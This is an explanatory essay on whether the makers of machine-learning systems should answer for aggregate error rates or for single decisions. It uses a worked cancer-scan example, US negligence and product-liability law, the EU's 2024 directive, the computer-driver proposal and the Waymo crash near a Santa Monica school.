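# Holding AI systems to account for their error rates or for single decisions

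## Two ways to judge a system that decides many times

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Hospitals use such systems to look for tumours on scans, insurers to sort claims, and carmakers to steer cars. One system makes the same kind of decision thousands or millions of times and gets some wrong. Its error rate is the number of wrong or harmful decisions divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which errors could occur, such as miles driven, scans read or claims decided.

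The people who build and run a system can answer for its mistakes in two ways. Under single-decision accountability, they answer for one decision, based on how the system and its users reached it and what it caused. Under aggregate accountability, they answer for the error rate over many decisions, regardless of what happened in any one of them. A doctor sued over a missed tumour faces the first kind. A drug company faces the second when a regulator withdraws its product for harming too many of the people who take it. Both kinds predate machine learning, which makes the choice between them harder because a system's makers usually know a good deal about its error rate but very little about whether its next decision will be wrong.

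### Why the rate comes before the cases

Conventional software is a list of commands of the form "if this, then that". *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a 2020 hiring system that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found had automatically rejected qualified women over 54 and men over 59. A programmer can write a cut-off like that in one line, and anyone who reads the line can tell which applicants it will reject before anyone applies.

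Hilbert, a communication scholar, likens this way of programming to a recipe, in which people supply the data and the steps and the computer works out the result. In machine learning, people supply the data and the goal, and the computer works out the steps. To make a scan reader, developers gather past scans for which they know whether the patient had cancer. They choose a loss function, a formula that penalises wrong answers. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, a little at a time to lower the total penalty. The result is a huge set of numbers that turns an image into an answer but contains no written rule such as "if the shadow is wider than eight millimetres, report it".

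To find the error rate, the developers keep some scans out of the training, run the finished model on them and count its mistakes. If it misses 60 of 1,000 cancers, they can expect it to miss about 6% of the cancers in future scans of the same sort, with a margin of error that shrinks as the test grows. They can list the 60 misses because they already know which test scans show cancer, but nobody knows that yet for future patients. If the developers had a dependable way to tell in advance which scans the model would get wrong, they would build it into the model and the error rate would fall. Many systems also have too many possible inputs to test them all. Hilbert estimates that the number of possible full-length prompts for GPT-4, an old language model from OpenAI, is about a 1 followed by 640,000 zeros.

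In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, the legal scholar Selbst (2020) argues that reliance on such tools strains the law of negligence, which depends on whether somebody took reasonable care. A hospital can foresee that its scan reader will make some errors, but a doctor looking at one result often cannot tell whether it is wrong.

Developers could reduce some of this ignorance with more effort, though. Rane (2026) argues that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, because it differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. Rane adds that developers could foresee more of it if they spent the time and money, but currently have little incentive to. Abungu (2026), in *Negligence Law Should Address the Foreseeability of Harms Caused by Autonomous AI*, objects to excusing a developer merely because the particular path to an injury was novel or obscure. Both have a point, as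 the scan reader illustrates. If it fails mostly on images from one brand of scanner, its misses will look random to each doctor, but a developer who sorts them by brand will see the pattern.

### One model as a policy

When one radiologist overlooks a tumour at the end of a long shift, a colleague might well have caught it. Hospitals that install the same AI model, however, run identical copies, so if one copy misclassifies an image, the others generally will too. Language models add some randomness to their answers, but every copy has the same odds of giving a particular answer. When the developer retrains the model and releases the new version, the change affects every later decision. Deciding how a model treats a faint shadow is therefore more like setting a policy for many cases than judging a single one.

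The AI company Anthropic applies this idea in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its language model, Claude, to behave. Because so many people send Claude messages, the document explains, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", and the best reply is the one that does best over everyone who might plausibly have sent the same message. The document gives the example of 1,000 users who all ask which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few may mean harm, but most are probably curious or worried about safety. The information is easy to find and gives little help to someone who wants to hurt people, so Claude should probably tell all of them what not to mix. It should be more reluctant to give step-by-step instructions for making such a gas.

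Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to hurt others, and to help with some tasks even if most senders mean ill, because the harm they could do is small. The test applies to all the senders together, so the answer about household chemicals may still have been the right policy even if one of the thousand goes on to poison somebody. The constitution describes only what Anthropic intends. Anthropic uses the text at several stages of training, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. The only way to find out how often the model departs from the intended policy is to count the cases.

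When a system is widely used, even a tiny percentage can also represent many people. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of the people who use its chatbot ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users and more than 20 billion messages, that comes to 630,000 people and 2 million messages a week. Hilbert offers these figures in a discussion of how often AI fails, but they measure how often a bad reply could do serious damage, not how many replies were bad.

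### The scan example

In an invented case, a hospital has scans from 1,000 patients, all of whom turn out to have cancer. Human readers miss 100 of the cancers, and a machine reading the same scans misses 60. Both totals include the same 35 cancers.

| | Machine finds it | Machine misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans find it** | 875 | 25 | 900 |
| **Humans miss it** | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| **Total** | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

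The machine finds 65 cancers that people missed and misses 25 that people would have found, so replacing the readers brings a net gain of 40. The hospital compares the machine's error rate of 6% with a benchmark, which here is the human readers' rate of 10%. The 25 patients whose cancers only the machine misses are newly harmed people, meaning that they would not have been harmed under the old practice. The example assumes that a missed cancer harms the patient, and it leaves out false alarms, which a real comparison would have to include.

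The number of newly harmed people depends on the overlap between the human misses and the machine's, as well as on the two error rates. With the same totals of 100 and 60, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 60. If it is 60, the machine harms nobody new and rescues 40 people, while if it is 0, the machine harms 60 new people and rescues 100. The net gain is 40 either way. If the two sets of misses were independent, they would share only about 6 cancers, so an overlap of 35 means that some tumours are hard for both humans and the machine to detect.

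Selbst imagines a hospital where AI cuts misdiagnoses in cancer screening from 10% to 5%. Selbst thinks machine errors differ in kind from human ones, and so expects almost no overlap between the patients the AI misdiagnoses and those doctors would have misdiagnosed. If so, doctors would have correctly diagnosed nearly all the patients harmed by the AI's errors. The small overlap is an assumption, and the true overlap will vary by task.

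It is also hard to identify the 25 patients whose cancers a human reader would have caught, because that requires both the machine and human readers to read every scan. Once the machine has replaced the human readers, the hospital will at best learn which 60 patients had missed cancers, but not which of them are among the 25. For any one of the 60, without other evidence, the chance that a human reader would have caught the tumour is 25 in 60, or about 42%.

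### Good systems, bad decisions and the patterns in between

Suppose one of the 25 had a tumour so plain that a first-year student would have seen it. The machine read that scan badly, but it is still the better reader overall. Now suppose a much worse machine, which misses 200 of the 1,000, finds a faint tumour that every human reader missed. It read that scan well, but the hospital would still be foolish to buy it. A wrong answer can also be a good decision. Some of the 35 tumours that both missed may have left no visible trace on the scan, in which case no reader could have done better.

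People can't always tell which sort of decision they are looking at. Selbst recalls the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, the program played a move so strange that one expert thought it had to be a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. A doctor who sees an odd reading on the screen faces the same problem, and may have to treat the patient before learning whether the reading is correct.

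The recurring pattern, a group of similar errors that probably share a cause, is a third level between the single decision and the total. For example, Oxford Law Blogs (2022) reported that in June 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered an investigation of Tesla's driving software, Autopilot, covering at least 830,000 cars. It followed a series of crashes into first responders' vehicles at the scene of earlier accidents. A human driver would have noticed the obstacle eight seconds before impact, but Autopilot kept going until the last second and then handed control back to the driver, too late to help.

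Any one of those crashes, viewed alone, might have passed for bad luck or an inattentive driver. The overall crash rate might not have revealed the problem either, because cars rarely encounter stopped fire engines. Someone had to compare similar crashes to find it. Similarly, if 15 of the 25 newly missed cancers turned out to be in the same corner of the scan, the developers would have something specific to fix, even though the machine was already better than the human readers.

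### Four things accountability can mean

People who call for accountability may be asking for any of four things, and each may fit a different level.

The comparison of 60 misses with 100 is directly relevant to permission to operate, the decision whether a system may be used at all. A regulator can learn almost nothing from one missed tumour about whether the machine should go on reading scans. But a single failure can matter a great deal if it reveals a danger too rare for the test to have caught, such as a fault that could disable every copy at once.

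Correcting a system means finding out why it makes errors and stopping them. An error rate shows that something needs correcting but not where, and a single error may have no cause that anyone can remove. Correction therefore works best on patterns of errors, although investigators can identify these only from records of individual cases.

Punishment depends on what people knew and did. Hilbert argues that every machine-learning system involves a chain of human choices: what to reward in training, which data to use, where to deploy the result, what to ask of it, and whether to act on harms discovered later. Courts can trace those choices to the people who made them. The error rate is a poor guide to whether those people behaved badly. A company that hid a known flaw did so even if its machine made fewer errors than the human readers, while a careful and honest company may have built a machine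 that made more.

Compensation is for injured people, who have bills to pay. Selbst observes that someone who cares only about preventing accidents may not mind much which legal rule does so, while someone who cares about redress wants to know whether the injured get anything and who pays. Selbst fears that AI will reduce injuries but take away the chance for those still injured to recover in negligence, and suggests looking for ways to pay them that do not depend on finding fault. Even then, somebody has to decide whom to pay. Paying all 60 patients would include 35 whom the old practice would also have failed, and paying only the other 25 requires identifying them.

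One judgment can combine several of these. In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a social media design case that Hilbert describes, a jury awarded both compensatory damages, which make up for a loss, and punitive damages, which penalise the defendant. But a decision on one need not settle the others. For example, a regulator could let the hospital keep its machine and order the developer to fix the blind corner, while a court imposed no punishment and an insurer paid the patients.

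### The question

Should those who build and run such a system answer for its error rate, for each wrong decision, or for both?

The argument for the rate is that it measures what the makers can most reliably know and control, and that it counts the 65 patients whom the machine saves, who will never appear in court as plaintiffs. If misses are penalised and rescues earn no credit, a hospital might sensibly keep its human readers and their 100 misses. The argument for the single decision is that harm happens to particular people. The 25 got nothing out of the improvement, and a good average could hide a careless error that might easily have been prevented. Hilbert holds that for the law "even a single case matters", and points out that the United States has prosecuted fewer than forty people for treason in over two centuries without anyone thinking the crime too rare to bother with. The comparison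 is imperfect, since treason is deliberate and a missed tumour usually is not, but courts do not ordinarily turn an injured person away because such injuries are rare.

Holding makers to both standards would give them a reason to improve average performance and to investigate each failure. It might also penalize them twice for the same mistakes, or keep a hospital from using a machine that would save 40 lives in 1,000. The extent of these effects depends on what each standard demands. A duty to compensate the 25 would burden a developer very differently from a duty to make no mistakes. People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whether the 25 have a moral claim that the 65 cannot cancel.

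## How the law finds fault in a single decision

Someone harmed by a single decision usually sues for negligence. In the United States, the plaintiff has to prove a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. The standard of proof, as Lawfare explains, is a likelihood above 50%. The wording of these requirements varies by state, but a patient suing over a tumour that a scan reader missed would have to prove roughly the same things anywhere in the country.

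### From duty to damage

The patient must first show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care. Doctors owe this duty to their patients, and drivers owe it to other people on the road, even when they use a machine. Selbst warns against treating an AI tool as if it alone made the decision, because a professional could then escape the duty "by buying a fancier computer" and pointing to its manufacturer. Developers owe a duty too, at least where physical injury is foreseeable. Courts have been much more reluctant to recognise duties to prevent purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should recognise such duties when a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots) behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

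Breach means falling short of reasonable care. The best-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept an attendant on board. Under Hand's formula, the defendant must take a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose a second human reading costs $20 a scan and a missed cancer costs the patient $200,000. If a second reading would catch a cancer that the machine missed in one scan out of 1,000, the probability of harm times its size (P × L) is $200, and the hospital should pay for the reading. If it would catch one in 50,000 scans, P × L is $4, and the hospital can reasonably skip it. P is a rate, so even a court that judges one decision needs to know how often decisions of that kind go wrong.

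With a learned system, the doctor who made the decision may not be the person best placed to take the precaution. The developer could spend $50,000 once to sort the test misses by brand of scanner, which would save $2 million if it prevented ten missed cancers. Selbst, who concentrates on the doctor, observes that no theory of negligence makes people pay for harm they could not have prevented by taking greater care. People who supervise machines have limited attention and reflexes, so telling them to watch more closely may achieve little. As users rely more on such tools, Selbst expects errors to stop being anyone's fault and become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology".

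To prove causation, the patient must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that it was a foreseeable kind of harm. If the alleged breach is replacing human readers with the machine, the patient has to show that a human would probably have found the tumour. In the scan example, the chance of that was about 42% for each patient, short of the required 50%. A radiologist who looks at the scan again and calls the tumour obvious could change those odds. Whether a statistic alone can prove causation is a separate dispute. Selbst adds that AI brings new security weaknesses into decisions that used to involve no software. If an attacker tampered with the image, a criminal whom the doctor had no way of noticing also helped cause the harm.

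AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, make foreseeability even harder to judge. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) considers harm that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. Yao would sort such cases by how the person and the agent interacted. Where the agent served only as a tool, the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings still work. Yao treats separately the cases in which user and agent planned together and those in which the agent deviated on its own, and borrows from the rules on people who act in concert. A court using this approach would have to examine how much of the plan came from the user.

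The last step, damage, is easy to show when a patient's cancer has spread. It is harder to show when a tool makes more mistakes with one group of patients than with others. Each doctor may have used the tool carefully, yet the group as a whole suffers more. Selbst doubts that rules about individual fault can deal with such a pattern.

Courts have adapted negligence to new machines before. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, accepts that the opacity of AI makes it hard to connect a person's conduct to an injury, but considers existing doctrines flexible enough to handle the problem. Selbst is less hopeful, because company secrecy, rapid development and differences between settings may keep judges from learning what careful use looks like. Selbst's pessimism is more convincing for users than for developers, who can compare many errors. But a patient who sues the developer still needs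 evidence from inside the company, which is expensive to get.

### Defective products

The patient could instead sue the manufacturer over a defective product. Selbst lists three kinds of defect in American law. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, as when a soda bottle explodes. A failure to warn means the manufacturer didn't tell users about a danger. A design defect is in the blueprint itself and so in every copy, which makes it the most likely complaint about a learned model.

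Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the risk-utility test, they weigh a design's risks against its benefits and call a product defective if the maker did not use a reasonable alternative design and the product is "not reasonably safe" as a result. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect.

Both tests are hard to apply to one missed tumour. A retrained model that finds this tumour may miss others that the old one found, so the plaintiff's "alternative design" has to be better overall. A plaintiff who finds a fixable pattern, such as errors on one brand of scanner, has a much stronger claim. The expectations test works better for errors that no competent person would make, like driving into a parked fire engine. It offers little guidance on faint shadows, because most patients don't know how many of them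 a scan reader should catch.

American courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Hilbert reports that the court treated the whole chatbot as a product, whereas most courts have examined software feature by feature. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, a finding that could have given the company a constitutional defence. The ruling let the case go forward but did not decide whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide either question in that case. Hilbert reports that families have filed dozens of other suits linking chatbots to suicides and psychotic breakdowns.

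### The EU's new rules for software

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and requires manufacturers to pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the directive covers AI and adds psychological harm to the losses a victim can recover. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers are also liable for defects caused by software updates they control.

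Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them by letting courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. Courts can also require the company to present that evidence in a form people can understand, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith. This could matter a great deal for a learned model, because its raw contents are a large set of numbers.

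The other help comes from presumptions, which a court adopts unless the company disproves them:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
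- If technical or scientific complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

A car that steers into a parked fire engine would probably count as an obvious malfunction. A patient whose tumour was missed by an AI scan reader would more likely rely on the presumption for complex cases, and would still need some evidence that the model was at fault. One missed tumour does not make the scan reader defective, because nobody is entitled to expect it to find every tumour. The directive therefore makes a defect easier to prove but does not settle how many errors a good product may make.

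The unpredictability of AI systems may also give their developers a defence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Member states can depart from this rule, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, as it has long done, while Germany generally retains the defence.

The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By about August, Reed Smith counted only three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December, under a correction to the original text, which said after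 9 December.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will have to pay if the agent injures someone, whereas the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear any financial losses their agents cause them. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

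### The computer driver

Most car crashes don't require an inquiry into the car's design. If a driver runs a red light and hits someone, a court can find the driver negligent without examining the engine. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, and William Widen, a law professor, want courts to be able to judge a computer driver the same way.

In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that legislatures create a new legal category, the "computer driver". A victim could then sue the manufacturer for ordinary negligence over how the software drove. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2023) define the standard as the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would be liable in negligence only if the software drove worse than that and somebody got hurt.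 It could still argue that the victim was partly to blame, as human drivers can now.

Koopman (2023) stresses in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* that the comparison is with a reasonable driver, not an average one. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Applied to the scan reader, a test like this would cover the 25 patients whose cancers only the machine missed, and any of the other 35 whose tumours an attentive reader would have found but the hospital's sometimes tired readers did not. The fact that the machine rescued 65 other patients would not reduce the damages.

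For cars that pass control back and forth between the computer and a person, Koopman and Widen would set a period after each handover in which the law could not blame the person for failing to react. They want to keep the person from becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a fault in the technology. Outside that period, the person could be responsible for not stepping in if they could reasonably have been expected to see the need.

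In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen support the scheme partly because they consider fault-based claims cheaper and more efficient than product liability for everyday accidents. Product claims would remain available, but Koopman told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that they should be a last resort and not the only option after a car runs a red light. Koopman and Widen also cite the American division of powers, in which the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. If the law classed driving software only as equipment, authority over driving could shift to the federal government.

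Of Koopman and Widen's reasons, the most relevant to error rates is that a good record does not excuse an offence. Somebody who saves a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and forty years of perfect driving would not clear a drunk driver who ran a red light. A good record may reduce the penalty, but guilt depends on the facts of the case. They see no reason to treat software differently, even if it halves the death rate.

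In the same article, an acceptably safe vehicle must avoid negligent driving but must also have a positive risk balance, meaning that it causes less total harm than human drivers do. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would instead combine the two conditions and call an algorithm negligent if it causes injuries more often than all the people and machines doing the same activity. Under that rule, a car from an excellent fleet could run a red light and hit a pedestrian without being negligent. That is an odd use of the word, and it would leave the pedestrian with no negligence claim. Gerhard Wagner, a legal scholar, by contrast objects to human-driver tests, arguing that comparing machines and people crash by crash is misleading because they fail in different situations.

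### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi operated by Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, published preliminary findings on 3 March. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the taxi had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was empty. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, passed in front of it and behind a large SUV, and crossed quickly into the taxi's path.

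The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, and hit her about 40 feet past the end of an adjacent zone with a 15 mph limit. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. On those figures, the computer driver did better than the human would have, and Waymo would owe nothing.

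Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, disputes the choice of human for the comparison. He argues that a careful driver would already have been more cautious, because children step out from between cars at school drop-off all the time. Waymo did not name its model, but Koopman thinks it resembles one called NIEON, which concerns how a driver responds once the danger is visible. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) likewise describes a method for modelling response times when a crash is imminent. Such a model can show that the machine reacts faster, but not that it approached the school at a sensible speed. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman also points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

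By Waymo's own figures, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going 15 mph instead of 17 and had braked equally hard from the same point. Under steady braking, the distance a car covers while slowing down is proportional to the fall in the square of its speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes only 15² = 225. A human driver who reacted later than the car could still have avoided her by approaching a few miles an hour more slowly than it did, though that speed would have had to be below 15 mph. Juries decide whether reasonable care required a lower speed when the driver is human, and they could decide it here without reading any code.

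The speed limit does not settle whether the taxi was at fault. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the taxi was probably speeding in the 15 mph zone moments earlier. That is possible, but the NTSB has not reported its speed there, and ordinary acceleration could also have taken it from 15 to 17 mph after it left the zone. An academic quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* defended Waymo by saying that its cars obey school-zone limits, unlike many people. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the taxi drove worse than the average motorist, but not to Koopman, who holds it to the standard of a careful motorist.

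The NTSB has not yet announced a probable cause, and its preliminary findings give no impact speed, so the 6 mph figure comes only from Waymo. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told Axios that the company should release its video. NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA frames the question much as Koopman does, as whether the car used appropriate caution given the hour, the school and the children nearby. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles because they all run the same generation of software.

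### Notices to the manufacturer

A driver who breaks a traffic law can get a ticket even if nobody is hurt. Since July 2026, under a 2024 law, California police officers who see a driverless car commit a violation can issue its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead of a ticket. The notice carries no fine of its own, but it goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the companies' permits and can restrict or suspend them.

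This puts part of the computer-driver idea into practice, because the manufacturer answers for a particular act of driving. But an officer can write a notice only for a traffic violation, and a car going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone may be driving carelessly without committing one. The notices also accumulate in one office. Fifty for the same illegal turn would point to a fault in the software, but to calculate an error rate, the department would need to know how many such turns the cars had made.

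## Judging a whole fleet by its accidents

Police notices and negligence suits both concern what a single car did on one occasion. Gerhard Wagner, the German legal scholar who objects to human-driver tests, thinks courts should instead consider the whole fleet when deciding whether a self-driving car's design is defective. He would have them ask whether all the cars running the same algorithm cause too many accidents in total, regardless of whether a reasonable driver would have avoided the accident before the court.

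### Wagner's argument

In *Robot Liability* (2018), Wagner disputes the common view that the EU's 1985 product liability directive imposed strict liability. Manufacturers were liable only if the product was defective, and courts decided that by weighing the cost of precautions and the probability and size of the harm, much as they do in negligence cases. A court can apply this test to a brake or a seat belt without much trouble, but Wagner writes that applying it to an algorithm is "no mean feat" because the algorithm determines how a whole fleet behaves.

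Wagner rejects judging a self-driving car by whether a careful human driver would have crashed, because people and machines fail in different cases. A computer doesn't drink, text or fall asleep, so it avoids many of the accidents that people cause, but a person would often have avoided the accidents it still causes.

Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes over a certain distance, while a self-driving fleet has 20, of which a careful driver would have avoided 15. Judged crash by crash, the fleet fails three times out of four. As the software gets better at the things people do badly, a growing share of its remaining crashes will look easy for a person to avoid. To pass the human-driver test every time, the software would have to match a careful person in every situation, with no credit for situations where it does better. Wagner thinks machines cannot meet that standard. Courts do not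 apply the reverse standard to people by blaming a driver for braking more slowly than a computer would have.

Under Wagner's alternative, a "system-oriented" defect test, a court would add up the accidents of every car running the algorithm, adjust for the distance driven, and compare the result with a benchmark. If the fleet has too many accidents, the design is defective in every car. Otherwise, a crash victim has no design claim, however badly the car drove, but could still sue over a fault in that one car, such as a broken sensor.

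The Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles, which Wagner discusses at the start of *The Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), are an awkward case for the fleet test. A human driver would have seen the obstacles in time, so the software would fail a human-driver test on these crashes alone. In a fleet test, they are a few entries in a long record, and the court would need the rest of it before deciding.

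### Too many compared with what?

Wagner admits that comparing an algorithm with its rivals, one natural benchmark for a court, gives an odd result, because every maker except the safest would be selling a defective product.

Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and three makers' fleets have 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. All three rates are more than two-thirds below the human rate, yet the second and third fleets would be judged defective because the first is safer. Their makers would pay for the same kind of crash for which the first maker would pay nothing. If the first fleet's rate then fell to 0.8, the other two would be further behind even if their software hadn't changed. The gap between 1.0 and 1.1 might also be due to chance.

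A court could soften the comparison by allowing some margin behind the leader. It could use the industry average, though some makers would always be worse than average. Or it could go back to the human rate, but all three fleets beat that easily, so it would excuse a maker that ignored a cheap fix its competitors had adopted years earlier. American courts already look for a reasonable alternative design, but that helps less here than it does with hardware. A rival's lower crash rate proves that a safer algorithm exists, but other makers can't learn how to build one from the rate alone, and they ordinarily can't take apart a rival's trained model as they could its seat belt.

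In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), the American law professor Mark Geistfeld proposes that a design's legal adequacy should depend on how well the whole system performed in testing before the car went on sale. The manufacturer would disclose the remaining risk through the insurance premium. If insurers expect one model to cause $300 of damage a year and another $900, a buyer can compare premiums to see which is safer without knowing anything about software.

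Geistfeld would still let victims sue the manufacturer for negligence if it failed to treat consumers and bystanders equally when designing the car, for instance by protecting passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Breaking a federal safety regulation would also count as negligence in itself. He argues that companies would face little uncertainty about what they might owe under this approach, and so it would ensure reasonable safety without holding back a technology that saves lives.

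Both proposals judge a design by its average performance. Geistfeld's avoids Wagner's difficulty if the law fixes the threshold in advance at, say, half the human crash rate, because a car that passes does not become defective when a rival's does better. But a test before sale covers only the software version tested, and companies now send out new versions every few weeks or months. The premium also has a narrower audience than it did when Geistfeld wrote. It informs someone who buys and insures a car, but not a pedestrian or a passenger who hails a robotaxi from a company that owns its entire fleet.

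### The German rule

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry chose a benchmark for a different decision, whether to allow such cars on the road at all. Koopman and Widen quote its second rule, under which a state may license automated systems only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks. Under its third rule, risks that technology cannot remove are acceptable as long as the balance stays positive. German carmakers in particular have since treated positive risk balance as their main guide to acceptable safety.

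Even if a fleet reduced harm overall, the commission wanted carmakers to minimise the risk to vulnerable road users, and it held that product liability should govern the harm that computer drivers cause. A fleet could therefore be licensed for reducing total harm, while its manufacturer still had to pay for a defect.

The second rule does not specify how large the reduction must be. Koopman and Widen cite a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves that popularised the idea of putting self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% better than human drivers. They also cite research by Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. A country that waited for a hundredfold improvement could miss the chance to save many lives, while one that allowed the cars at 10% better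 might find that the public turned against them after a few bad crashes.

### What a total can hide

Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to the standard of a careful human driver. They regard a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient, and several of their objections concern problems that can occur even when the overall accident figures are good.

One is what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. In their example, self-driving cars have a death rate 10% below that of ordinary traffic, but the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The computer driver is worse than a person would be in the same vehicle. In an invented case, ordinary traffic might have 100 crashes, people driving new cars with automatic braking 80, and the computer driving those new cars 90. The self-driving fleet would then have 10 fewer crashes than ordinary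 traffic but 10 more than people driving the same cars. Something like this may have already happened. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall of early adopters of a driver-assistance feature, who had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off, although they still did much better than the average American vehicle.

Wagner can easily reply that the benchmark was badly chosen, and that a court can correct this by comparing the fleet with people driving equally well-equipped cars. The data may be hard to get, especially for a vehicle with no steering wheel, but the principle of judging the fleet still holds.

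Common-cause failure is more troublesome. Forecasts from past crash rates usually assume that crashes happen independently, as they mostly do among human drivers, but cars with identical software can all fail together. A faulty update might cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it. Koopman and Widen add that a power cut affecting traffic lights or an overloaded mobile network could disrupt hundreds of cars at once. The fleet would then fail on its crash count, as Wagner could point out, but only after people had been hurt. A good driving record is little evidence that the next update will be safe, so Koopman and Widen also want manufacturers to follow industry safety standards that require them to look for such hazards beforehand.

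Koopman and Widen's best-known objection is risk transfer, in which total harm falls but some group suffers more. They quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which "may not be acceptable" even though it saves 900 lives overall. A 2020 European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles went further and recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if the total falls. Koopman and Widen also invent a more extreme case, in which road deaths halve but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but cars rolling through stop signs cause all the rest. They concede that both cases may be too specific to be likely.

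Wagner could respond that a court could apply the fleet test separately to pedestrians, cyclists and children near school buses, and find a defect if the cars did badly in any category. Geistfeld's duty to treat bystanders and customers equally would have some of the same effect. But the categories can be divided too finely. Every accident is unique if described in enough detail, and for a category containing one accident, a court would again have to ask whether a person would have avoided it. Courts might sensibly accept only categories that someone could have named in advance and that come up often enough to measure.

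A second reply seems stronger. Since Wagner ties defect to the cost of precautions, a fleet, even one that causes fewer accidents than human drivers, could have "too many accidents" because its maker failed to prevent some that it could have prevented cheaply. In the school-bus case, all the deaths happen in one easily described situation, and software that keeps a car still until the bus has finished would probably not cost much. A maker that hadn't installed it would fail the fleet test even if deaths fell by half. Koopman and Widen's own explanation is similar, as they predict that people will object to systematic losses that a manufacturer could reduce at reasonable cost, whatever the net effect.

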